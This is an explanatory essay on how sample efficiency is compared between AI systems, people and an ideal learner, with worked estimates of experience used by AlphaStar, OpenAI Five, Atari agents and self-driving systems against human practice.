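# How efficiently AI systems, people and an ideal learner learn from experience

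## What the two ratios compare

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers use it to compare learning algorithms with one another and machines with people. AI systems have often been less sample-efficient than people, and many of the best-known ones needed far more practice or text than anyone could get through in a lifetime. People presumably need more experience than the best possible learner would. Researchers usually estimate both gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

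AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II and presented in 2019, is a standard example. According to the forum essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, it could not learn the game from scratch by trial and error. It first imitated 971,000 games between people, then practised against versions of itself for the equivalent of thousands of years. People master the game in a few years. Dividing the two times gives a factor of about a thousand, but that figure depends on several decisions, including whether to count the 971,000 human games.

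Experience means the observations and actions a learner gets from a task. It can be measured in hours, games, single actions or, for language, tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads). A ratio makes sense only if both learners' experience is measured in the same unit, and even closely related units can give very different ratios. The AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has a model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. Counting attempts instead of tasks would make the model's total hundreds or thousands of times larger but would barely change the student's.

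Simulated time is the total hours of play inside a game or simulator, counted at the speed a person would play and added up across all copies running in parallel. AlphaStar's thousands of years are simulated time, and its training took far less real time.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude make a factor of 1,000. The number of orders of magnitude in a factor is its base-10 logarithm, so a factor of 2 is about 0.3 orders and a factor of 30 is about 1.5. This scale suits the subject because the estimates are loose. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that large language models get four or five orders of magnitude more language data than a child. Patel estimates that people are between thousands and millions of times more sample efficient than current models, a range of three orders of magnitude.

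### The two formulas

Let E(p) be the experience a learner needs to reach performance p. Then:

AI-to-human ratio at p = E_AI(p) / E_human(p)

human-to-ideal ratio at p = E_human(p) / E_ideal(p)

E_ideal is the amount of experience needed by the practical ideal learner, the best learning procedure that buildable hardware could run, given stated starting knowledge and the same access to the task. A high ratio means that the learner in the numerator is the less efficient one. The AI-to-human ratio falls below 1 wherever a system learns a task from less experience than a person does. The human-to-ideal ratio is always at least 1 if the person and the ideal learner start from the same knowledge and buildable hardware could run the brain's learning procedure, because that procedure is then one of the candidates for the ideal.

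Both ratios depend on p, sometimes strongly. In an invented example, a person scores 100h/(h + 10) on a test after h hours of practice, and an AI system scores 80h/(h + 1,000). Both scores rise quickly at first and then level off, the person's towards 100 and the system's towards 80. To reach a score of p, the person therefore needs 10p/(100 − p) hours and the system needs 1,000p/(80 − p) hours.

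| Target score p | Person (hours) | AI system (hours) | AI-to-human ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 333 | 133 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 15 | 3,000 | 200 | 2.3 |
| 75 | 30 | 15,000 | 500 | 2.7 |
| 79 | 37.6 | 79,000 | 2,100 | 3.3 |
| 80 | 40 | never | infinite | – |

The learners are the same in every row, but the ratio depends on the performance level chosen for the comparison. A researcher who chooses 60 will report a factor of 200, one who chooses 79 will report 2,100, and both will be correct. The system never reaches 80, however long it practises, so at that level E_AI and the AI-to-human ratio are both infinite. The best chess programs play at a level no person has reached, so at that level E_human is infinite, the AI-to-human ratio is zero, and the human-to-ideal ratio has no finite value.

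Efficiency is defined by the experience needed to reach a fixed level, mainly because comparing scores after a fixed amount of experience gives a ratio that depends on how the test assigns points. After 30 hours, the person in the example scores 75 and the system about 2.3. The person's score is 32 times the system's, a ratio with little relation to the 500 in the table. If the examiners squared every score, the 32 would become about 1,000. The ratio of experience would not change, because squaring changes the number assigned to the target level but not the hours needed to reach it.

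Multiplying the two ratios cancels E_human and leaves E_AI(p) / E_ideal(p), the whole distance from the AI system to the ideal. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum:

log₁₀(E_AI / E_ideal) = log₁₀(E_AI / E_human) + log₁₀(E_human / E_ideal)

Suppose the practical ideal learner could reach a score of 75 in 3 hours. The person needs 30 hours and the system 15,000, so the system needs 500 times as many hours as the person, and the person needs 10 times as many as the ideal learner. The product of these two ratios is 5,000. In orders of magnitude, the ratios are 2.7 and 1, which add up to 3.7.

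E_human cancels only if it is the same quantity in both fractions, and it seldom is. An AI-to-human estimate might be based on years of play at a commercial game, and a human-to-ideal estimate on a few hundred button presses in a psychology laboratory. The task, the target and the assumptions about what the person already knew would all differ. Adding two such figures gives a number with no clear meaning. The sum is also undefined at levels no person reaches, because one logarithm is minus infinity and the other plus infinity. Anyone who knew E_AI and E_ideal could still divide them directly.

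### Experience, calendar time, computation and money

A statement that a system "takes longer to learn" than a person can refer to experience, calendar time, computation or money. The ratios above compare amounts of experience. Calendar time is how long the training lasts, computation is the number of arithmetic operations the learner performs, and money is the total cost of the training.

Experience and calendar time come apart because software can practise in many places at once. If N copies of a system play at s times human speed for a calendar time T, then

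simulated time = N × s × T

With 1,000 copies at ten times human speed, a tenth of a year (about five weeks) yields 1,000 years of simulated time. Doubling the number of copies would halve the wait, but the system would still have 1,000 years of experience, so its sample efficiency would be the same. A person has one body and plays at human speed, so for people simulated time is the same as hours spent playing. The formula measures how much the system plays, not how much it learns. Copies that play simultaneously typically use the same version of the system, so none of them can benefit from what another is just finding out, and the system may well learn less from 1,000 years of play in parallel than from 1,000 years in sequence.

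Computation can replace experience up to a point. A learner that studies the recording of one game a hundred times performs many more operations but gathers no new experience. A larger network performs more operations on each observation and may learn more from it. Two systems with equal sample efficiency can therefore use very different amounts of computation, and a developer with plenty of one resource, computation or experience, will use it to make up for a shortage of the other. When a simulator can easily generate more play, developers have had little reason to limit how much their systems use. Part of a large AI-to-human ratio in games may come from the choice to use more play rather than from the limits of the algorithms.

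An AI company can make money from a model with poor sample efficiency, at least on tasks common enough that the company can prepare the model for them in advance. Patel points out that it would never pay to train a human programmer who had to read every public code repository before becoming competent, because the reading would take most of a working life and the graduate could then work on only one project at a time. An AI company can afford the equivalent because it trains a model once and spreads the expense over billions of sessions. The ratio is likely to matter more in unusual work, where there is little relevant experience to buy.

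### Choices behind every estimate

Four choices can each change an AI-to-human ratio by a factor of ten or more, so an estimate is hard to interpret if any of them is left unspecified.

- The target level. The table shows what happens when p moves. Real games add the difficulty of establishing that two players are at the same level at all. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* examines the speed at which AlphaStar and people act and the different ways in which they see the game. Either difference could win matches for a player whose grasp of strategy is no better, so equal results need not mean that both have learned the same amount.

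- Starting knowledge, which covers everything a learner brings from evolution, design, earlier life or earlier training. Driving is the usual example. Patel gives a teenager about 20 hours of practice, and claims that even with the 16 years of life before it the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is roughly 93,000 hours, some 4,700 times the 20 hours of lessons. Leaving the childhood out would therefore add another 3.7 orders and bring the gap to about seven. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) insists on keeping it in, and likens driving lessons to fine-tuning, a short last stage of training on top of a general one that took some two decades.

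- Whose experience to count. Developers may train a whole population of agents against one another and keep the best. If 100 agents each play for a century, the project has used 10,000 years and the winner has lived through 100, a difference of two orders of magnitude. The total is the right figure for what the method needs if the others were necessary as opponents; the single agent's share is closer to what one learner absorbed. People raise the same problem in a milder form, because a player who studies a strategy guide profits from thousands of games that other people played.

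- Whether imagined practice counts. This is practice inside a model of the task that the learner has built from real experience. A chess player at the board considers many positions that never arise, and if she works through a hundred for every one that does, including them makes her experience about a hundred times larger and the AI-to-human ratio smaller by the same factor. Some AI systems also rehearse in models they have learned, and for them the adjustment goes the other way. AlphaStar's games against itself do not fall under this heading. The actual StarCraft program determined the outcome of every move, so they were real experience of the game, however artificial the setting.

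Applying a rule to only one side distorts the result. If an estimate leaves out a person's childhood because it was not practice at the task, it should also leave out the general training an AI system had before it started on the task. The effect of this choice also depends on the target level. A person's starting knowledge matters most at low levels, where common sense alone gets a beginner some of the way, and probably less near the top, where most of what an expert knows is specific to the game.

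### Guesses at both gaps together

Few people have tried to place AI systems, people and the ideal on one scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made an early drawing of the upper part, from people to the ideal, in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He drew a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the left end and a long empty stretch to their right, expressing the opinion that people are far below the theoretical optimum. The drawing has no units and includes no AI system, and its line represents intelligence, which does not necessarily rise and fall with sample efficiency.

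Yudkowsky has also estimated the brain's energy efficiency. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a critique of his views, quotes him as saying that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. That is a gap of 5.7 orders of magnitude, but it doesn't measure how efficiently the brain learns from experience. A brain that ran on two millionths of the power but was otherwise unchanged would need just as many games to learn StarCraft.

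People in forum discussions of how far software improvements could go sometimes estimate both gaps at once. One guess puts human learning efficiency five orders of magnitude above that of current AI, and the ultimate physical limits eight orders above that. Its defenders call the total of thirteen plausible but highly uncertain. They argue that evolution has not finished optimising how people learn, that the brain has far more connections than a lifetime of data can train, and that people spend only a small part of their time in concentrated study. One reply to the first argument is that learning in the first year or two of life already looks close to an evolutionary optimum, which would leave room for improvement mainly at later ages.

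The eight orders of magnitude are very hard to believe as a difference in experience. If a person needs 1,000 hours to become good at a game, a learner that needed 100 million times less would have to learn from 0.036 seconds of play. That is about two frames on an ordinary monitor, too little to see an opponent do anything. However clever a learner is, it can't use information it hasn't received, so for a skill of this kind most of the eight orders would have to be savings in something else, probably computation.

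## How much simulated play game-playing systems have needed

Most of the large AI-to-human ratios come from a few game-playing systems that DeepMind and OpenAI built between 2017 and 2022. These systems learned wholly or mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. In self-play, the program plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and nobody has to supply games between people.

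### Why self-play uses so many games

The program is usually a neural network that takes in the state of the game and assigns a probability to every available action. Its connections start with random strengths, so its first actions are random. After each batch of games, the training software makes the actions that went better than expected slightly more probable and the others slightly less. The altered network then plays the next batch.

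The network learns very little from any single game. A win or a loss is one bit of information, and in the team game Dota 2 it arrives after about 20,000 decisions. Many of those decisions made no difference to the result, and some of the winner's were mistakes, so the software has to average over many games before it can tell good decisions from lucky ones. Developers can speed up learning by also rewarding intermediate successes. When OpenAI (2018) rewarded only winning in a one-against-one version of Dota 2, training was about ten times slower and partly stalled.

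Random exploration is also a poor way to find strategies that need many correct steps in a row. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground troops. Its results get worse when it first builds aircraft, because it has not yet learned to use them, and chance variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile. Old games also quickly become less useful for training, because they record what a weaker network did against a weaker opponent. Many training methods use each game only once or twice.

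OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 system, took decades of simulated play to learn the basics of the game. Its characters at first wandered aimlessly around the map. According to OpenAI, basic ideas such as gathering resources emerged after several hours of training, and common human strategies after several days. The system was then playing 180 years of Dota 2 a day, so four hours of training amounted to 30 years of play.

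### AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that it reached a superhuman level after about 20 million games, or four hours of training, and played about 44 million games in a longer training run. A person who played ten games a day for twenty years would have played 73,000. AlphaZero's totals are about 270 and 600 times that, which is one of the smaller gaps between game-playing systems and people. These counts leave out moves that were considered but not played.

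The same work mentions FUSc#, a chess program from 2008 that improved considerably after 119 games. Its developers estimated that it would need more than 50,000 training games, hundreds of times fewer than AlphaZero used. But FUSc# peaked at a rating of about 2,000, the level of a good club player, and it started with human-designed rules for evaluating positions. Because the two programs differed in target level and starting knowledge, the difference in games is weak evidence of which learning method was more efficient.

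The total was much larger for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. OpenAI Five learned without any human games and beat the world champions in April 2019. By then it had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months, at an average of 250 years a day, according to OpenAI (2019). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system trained on only 180 days of the ten months because of restarts, which is why the total is not closer to 75,000 years.

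The bots' games ran at about half normal speed because, according to Berner and colleagues, the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. At half speed, fitting 250 years of play into a day takes roughly 180,000 simultaneous games. The news site PCGamesInsider.biz wrongly described the bots as playing at a vastly accelerated rate.

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman compared the bots' practice with the time a person needs to become a professional. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk Trained For Thousands* gives that time as at least 12,000 hours, and PCGamesInsider.biz gives it as up to 20,000. Brockman concluded that the system played 100 human lifetimes a day. This is roughly right if a lifetime means a professional's practice, because 180 years of play a day is 1.58 million hours, or 79 to 131 times that practice. The full 45,000 years is 394 million hours,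 or 20,000 to 33,000 times a professional's practice. If that practice is rounded to 10,000 hours, the ratio is about 39,000.

One could also count each hero's experience separately. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) did this and counted 900 years of play a day instead of 180. Counting the full run this way gives 225,000 years and a ratio of almost 200,000. This is defensible because copies of one network controlled all five heroes and the network learned from each one's experience. But a comparison with a human team also has to add together the five players' hours, which brings the ratio back down to 39,000.

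The total also depends on how well the system plays. OpenAI reports that its system had trained on about 10,000 years of play by August 2018, when it lost to professionals at The International, the game's main tournament. That is 8,800 times as long as 10,000 hours. The version that beat the champions eight months later had 4.5 times as much experience and won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version.

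The 45,000 years may overstate how much play a single run with the final design would have needed. The developers changed the network or the rules it played under more than twenty times without starting again, so some of the play presumably went into adapting to the changes. But the figure understates the play needed to learn the full game, which a professional's 10,000 hours cover. OpenAI Five learned only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules chose the order in which it bought items. When OpenAI tried 25 heroes for several weeks, the system reached about the 95th percentile of players but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match.

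### AlphaStar

AlphaStar's ratio is often hard to pin down because DeepMind built two main versions, and writers take figures from both. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presented the version that had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in December 2018. Training lasted 14 days, and each agent (a separately learning player) experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft II. Ten thousand hours of human practice is 1.14 years of continuous play, so one agent had up to about 175 times as much. Multiplying 200 years by the several hundred agents would not give the total for this version, because new agents branched off from existing ones and shared part of their history.

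Vinyals and colleagues describe the later version, which played anonymously on the game's public servers in 2019 and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games from players in the top 22%. At about ten minutes each, these games last 18.5 years in total, or twice that if both players' experience counts. It then trained by self-play in what DeepMind called a league, a population of twelve learning agents. Three of them, one for each of the game's races, were meant to play well in general. The other nine searched for weaknesses, either in the three main agents or in the league as a whole. The software regularly saved frozen copies of all twelve as additional opponents, so the league grew to almost 900 players.

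The paper's description of the training machinery allows an estimate of the total. For each agent, the software processed about 50,000 decisions a second. Decisions were on average 0.37 seconds of game time apart, and the software used each piece of play twice. Then:

50,000 × 0.37 / 2 ≈ 9,250 seconds of new play per second of training

9,250 × 44 days ≈ 407,000 days ≈ 1,100 years per agent

1,100 years × 12 agents ≈ 13,400 years

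Each agent had 16,000 games in progress at once, so at 9,250 seconds of play per second, each game would have run at about 0.6 times normal speed. That is plausible, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. However, Vinyals (2019), in the *Reporting Summary* that *Nature* requires, reports around 130 million full games between agents "for the league analysis". At ten minutes each, these would total about 2,500 years of play. If they were the training games, the estimate of 13,400 years is about five times too high, but they may only have been the games used to rank the agents against one another.

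The league's 13,400 years of play were about 12,000 times the practice of a person with 10,000 hours, and each agent had about 1,000 times that person's practice. Comparing 12,000 with 175 therefore mixes two changes, from one agent to twelve and from the first version to the second. The league's total is the better measure of how much play the method required, because the agents that looked for weaknesses improved the main ones. In a smaller test with chess-style ratings, Vinyals and colleagues found that main agents reached 1,540 points when they trained only among themselves and 1,824 when the league included both kinds of challenger.

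| System | Experience counted | Human practice | AI-to-human ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, first version, one agent | 200 years | 10,000 hours | 175 | 2.2 |
| AlphaStar, later version, one agent | about 1,100 years | 10,000 hours | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| AlphaStar, later version, all agents | about 13,400 years | 10,000 hours | 12,000 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI Five, hours of games | 45,000 years | 10,000 hours | 39,000 | 4.6 |
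| OpenAI Five, five heroes counted separately | 225,000 years | 10,000 hours | 200,000 | 5.3 |

The human games barely affect these ratios, since 18.5 years is less than 2% of what a single later agent played, but they greatly helped the learning. Imitation alone produced an agent better than 84% of ranked players. In the smaller test, an agent without any human data scored 149 after what must have been decades of play, while the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scored 418. AlphaStar evidently learned far more from an hour of games between good players than from an hour of its own early self-play. Any single total hides this difference because it counts both kinds of hours equally.

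AlphaStar also improved much more slowly towards the end. After 27 of the 44 days of training, or roughly 680 years of play per agent, it was in the top 0.5% of players. It needed about 430 more years to reach the top 0.15%.

### Atari games

The Atari suite is a set of 57 simple video games from an old home console, which researchers have used for years to compare reinforcement-learning methods. The human scores come from a tester who had about two hours of practice on each game. These scores are a far lower target than professional StarCraft play, so general knowledge matters more. Anyone who has seen a ladder or a key knows roughly what to do with one on the screen.

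DeepMind's Agent57 was the first program to beat the human score on all 57 Atari games. It learned each game separately, and the slowest took 78 billion frames to do so. At 60 frames a second, that is about 361,000 hours, or 41 years, of play. This is about 180,000 times as long as two hours of human practice, a difference of 5.3 orders of magnitude.

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried to match Agent57's result with less experience. Their agent, MEME, beat the human score on every game within 390 million frames, or about 1,800 hours of play. That is still 900 times what the person had, but one two-hundredth of what Agent57 needed.

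Much of the saving came from learning more from each frame. Agent57 has 32 policies, or ways of playing, some more adventurous than others, and trains each one only on the play it collected itself. MEME trains every policy on the play from all of them. It also reuses stored play more often and has a deeper network. Changes like these normally make training unstable, and most of the paper is about preventing this.

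The factor of 200 is the improvement in the hardest case, because both totals run until the last of the 57 games is won. On the median game, MEME needed 35 times fewer frames than Agent57. The improvement ranged from a factor of 9 on Road Runner to 721 on Skiing. "Two orders of magnitude better" is therefore accurate for the suite as a whole but overstates the improvement on a typical game, which was about one and a half orders of magnitude.

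Other researchers fix the amount of play in advance and compare scores. The usual limit is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours, which is close to what the human tester had. Systems such as EfficientZero and Dreamer, which also practise inside learned models of the game, have done well with very little real play. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a small limit leads researchers to focus on games in which rewards are easy to find. It is unclear whether a program that starts from nothing could solve some of the other games in that time.

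### Ninety games and a program that builds theories

The figures for people so far are rough. One is a round number for a professional career, and the other is a single tester's two hours. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) measured human play more carefully in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They had 300 people play a set of 90 video games, recorded every action, and compared the results with those of several programs on the same games. The games are simpler than Atari's but varied. Some need fast reactions, and many need a plan with several steps before any reward.

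People typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions, and could then handle new levels with different layouts. Two standard deep-learning programs, DDQN and Rainbow, had made little or no progress by then. In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. DDQN won the first level as fast as people did, but it took 250,000 actions to win the first two levels and did not win the other three within a million. The median person finished all five in fewer than 1,000 actions. In Butterflies, DDQN won four levels in as few as 20,000 actions and then failed the fifth because of a small change in the obstacles.

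A ratio of experience would be infinite wherever DDQN failed to finish. The researchers instead gave every player a score for learning efficiency:

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps to completion)

Suppose a person wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps, and a program wins two in 250,000 and gets no further. The person's score is 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. The program's score, counting steps only up to the last level it won, is 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower. The measure is always finite, but it combines how far a learner got with how fast, so a score 1,600 times lower does not mean that 1,600 times as much practice would have closed the gap.

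On this measure, DDQN was less efficient than people by a factor of more than 100 on 67 of the 90 games, more than 1,000 on 45, and more than 10,000 on 22. Rainbow did no better on average, although it learns Atari games faster than DDQN. The researchers point out that both programs act mostly at random for their first 1,000 actions, and people have usually finished by then.

The researchers also built a program, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), whose learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. It was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games and less efficient on about a third. EMPA learns a description of the game's rules: what kinds of object there are, how they move, what happens when two of them touch, and what wins or loses. After each observation it calculates how probable different descriptions are, and it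 uses the most probable one to simulate the results of possible actions. If it has not yet observed what happens when two kinds of object touch, it plans how to bring them together so that it can observe the result. A version that explored at random failed badly on many games.

EMPA starts with a lot of knowledge. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of finding them in an image, and it writes its theories in a subset of the language that the games' designers used to write the rules. Even with only ten kinds of object, that subset allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. Picking out one of them takes only about 125 bits if all are equally likely, so it isn't surprising that a few hundred well-chosen actions can be enough. A network that starts with random connections has no such set of possible games to choose from.

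People also start with ideas about objects, goals and causes, and the researchers gave EMPA its knowledge to imitate this. They say the deep-learning programs were not meant as serious rivals, because they were not designed to use such knowledge or to learn as quickly as possible. The study is good evidence that the right starting knowledge can remove a 1,000-fold gap on simple games. It is weaker evidence about learning methods, because EMPA and DDQN differ in both starting knowledge and learning method. It also does not show that a program could acquire the knowledge on its own with reasonable resources. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test built from unfamiliar games, puts current general-purpose models in a position more comparable to people's.

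### Speed, sight and precision

AI Impacts measured how fast the first AlphaStar acted in its matches against MaNa. In one game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa's higher average didn't necessarily give him an advantage, because his busiest moments came early, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, when actions mattered more.

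In games between professionals, the busiest five seconds of combat usually reached a rate of 200 to 350 actions a minute. AlphaStar's lowest peak in any win over MaNa was just under 500, with no misplaced clicks. It could also see everything the rules allowed it to see on the map at once, while MaNa had to move a camera. AI Impacts concluded, with some hesitation, that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed.

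DeepMind disagreed and credited better decisions. As evidence, it trained an agent that had to use a camera, and this agent was almost as strong in the company's internal ratings. MaNa beat a prototype of it in a public match, but the prototype had trained for only seven days, so the defeat is only weak evidence against DeepMind's view.

The objection applies much less to the later AlphaStar, which used a camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. A professional player approved these conditions. It still didn't have to use a mouse or hands, and it received lists of units instead of an image. OpenAI Five had larger advantages. At every step it received about 16,000 numbers describing the whole visible game, while a person has to click around to find the same information. Its average reaction time in 2018 was 80 milliseconds, which is faster than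 a person's.

Correcting for such advantages makes the AI-to-human ratio larger. If the first AlphaStar's strategy was only as good as that of a person with 2,000 hours of practice, and speed made up the difference, the right ratio for strategy is about 880 rather than 175. Nobody knows how many hours of human practice its strategy actually matched, and the correction for the later version should be much smaller. Counting what the professional had learned before taking up the game would lower the ratio.

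### Cheap games and the incentive to save them

A common objection to all these ratios is that simulated games were easy to generate, and the developers weren't trying to use fewer of them. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes self-play as a way to use computing power in place of collected data, possible mainly where competition between two players generates the data needed.

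OpenAI's account supports the objection. OpenAI expected to need new ideas for Dota 2 but found that it mostly needed scale. After losing in 2018, it increased its computation eightfold, mainly by training for longer. It named reducing the amount of experience needed as a challenge for the field to take up after the victory. The networks were also small, with about 159 million adjustable numbers in OpenAI Five and 139 million in AlphaStar, and larger ones might have learned more from each game.

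MEME is the best evidence for the objection. Its developers worked at the same company as Agent57's and started from the same design. They cut the play required for the slowest game by a factor of 200 within about two years, once they made that their goal. At least 2.3 of Agent57's 5.3 orders of magnitude were therefore avoidable. The other factor of 900 remained after a serious attempt to reduce it, but that was only one attempt, and a person's starting knowledge is a large advantage on this benchmark.

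The objection is less convincing for the larger games, because simulating them took a lot of computation. Dota 2's program takes milliseconds to advance the game by one step, while a chess program takes nanoseconds, and OpenAI was using 128,000 processor cores by mid-2018. A method that needed a tenth of the games would have freed most of those cores. The computation was a greater constraint for teams with smaller budgets. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to reproduce AlphaStar's kind of training with far less computation, used 13,440 processor cores and 309,571 human games, compared with AlphaStar's 50,400 cores and 971,000 games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) removes self-play and tests what a program can learn from a fixed set of recorded human games. The set contains over 30 years of play, about 26 times a professional's 10,000 hours.

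OpenAI and DeepMind would presumably have used a much more efficient method for these games if one had been ready, but they had no reason to spend years developing one when using more machines was enough.

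## Which earlier and imagined experience should count

The figure of 10,000 hours for a professional StarCraft or Dota 2 player leaves out everything the player learned before taking up the game, whereas AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had learned nothing before they began training. The comparison may therefore make people seem to learn faster than they do. Some newer programs need little real play because they practise inside a model of the game that they have learned, so anyone comparing them with people also has to decide whether to count that practice.

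### What people know before they start playing

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's prior knowledge helps them in an unfamiliar game. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They also made other versions, most of which kept the rules and layout but changed the graphics to hide what things were. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

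| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Time compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual pattern of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 2.6 |
| Objects look like something else (spikes like ice cream, the key like a hazard) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 3.4 |
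| As with the disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 4.2 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 | 4.3 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden together | 20 | 40 | 11 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The most useful knowledge was very general. Hiding what the objects were roughly doubled the time players took, but hiding where they were, by surrounding them with decoys, quadrupled it.

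With all the cues hidden, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes probably underestimates the time people in general would need, because the players who gave up presumably found the game harder than those who finished.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning agent, but on a smaller game, because the large one was too hard for any program they had. The agent's only rewards were for finishing the game and for reaching situations it could not yet predict (a "curiosity" reward). It needed about 4 million actions. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the usable surfaces made no significant difference, but the agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think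 this is because it used a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of the image and so tends to treat similar-looking things the same way.

The ratio of AI to human actions falls when people lose some of their starting knowledge. On the small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with disguised ones. The agent needed about 4 million either way, so the ratio fell from about 1,300 to about 600. If hiding every cue slowed people by a factor of 11, as it did on the large game, the ratio would fall to about 120, reducing the original gap from 3.1 orders of magnitude to 2.1. The figure of 120 is an extrapolation. The agent's results are averages over successful runs only.

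The remaining factor of about 100 does not have to come from a better learning method, because people still knew a lot, including that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left, and that games have goals. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they found extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

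The factor of 11 may also overstate how much the hidden knowledge helps. Disguised graphics can give players false expectations, which may be worse than having none. People took longer when objects looked like something else than when they looked like plain blocks. A cluttered screen may also be harder to read regardless of what the player knows, and the agent was not tested on a version with every cue hidden at once.

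Starting knowledge can also make people learn less. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

### Driving, counted three ways

For driving, the choice of starting knowledge makes far more than a tenfold difference. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives totals of about 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla customers using the company's supervised self-driving software. Both totals have presumably grown since. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, those distances take 8 million and 400 million hours.

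| Human experience counted | Hours | Ratio for Waymo | Ratio for Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving lessons | 20 | 400,000 (5.6 orders) | 20 million (7.3 orders) |
| Lessons and 16 years of waking life | 93,000 | 86 (1.9 orders) | 4,300 (3.6 orders) |
| The lives of one line of ancestors over 500 million years | 4.4 trillion | 0.000002 (−5.7 orders) | 0.00009 (−4.0 orders) |

Patel estimates that the gap is still three to four orders of magnitude after including childhood, which fits Tesla's total but not Waymo's road miles. But Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles. Each billion miles is 40 million hours of driving, or about 430 times a 16-year-old's waking life, so counting the simulated miles brings Waymo close to Patel's range or into it.

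Miles driven are only a rough measure of training data. Waymo's cars covered many of those miles with software that could already drive, neither company necessarily trains on every mile, and most miles probably contain little that is new. Childhood is also a rough measure of relevant experience. A teenager has spent thousands of hours judging distances and predicting what other people will do, but also thousands of hours on things that have nothing to do with traffic. Including all 16 years gives the lowest reasonable ratio and including none gives the highest, so the fair figure for Waymo's road miles is somewhere between 86 and 400,000.

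The comparison also mixes skill levels, because 20 hours of lessons produce a beginner, while the companies want a system that drives better than most people. Someone who has driven for an hour a day for ten years has 3,650 hours of practice. Using that figure instead of 20 hours lowers Waymo's ratio from 400,000 to about 2,200. If childhood experience also counts, the extra driving practice barely changes the ratio.

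Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, agrees that comparing a teenager's lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. But he argues that a fair comparison would still leave part of the gap. No known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

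*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* and the discussion below it reply that the network has to be small enough to run on the car's computer. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while the machines that run a large language model typically have about 1,100. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same level. The essay's writer gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years (17,500 hours) of varied real driving, which is about a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking life.

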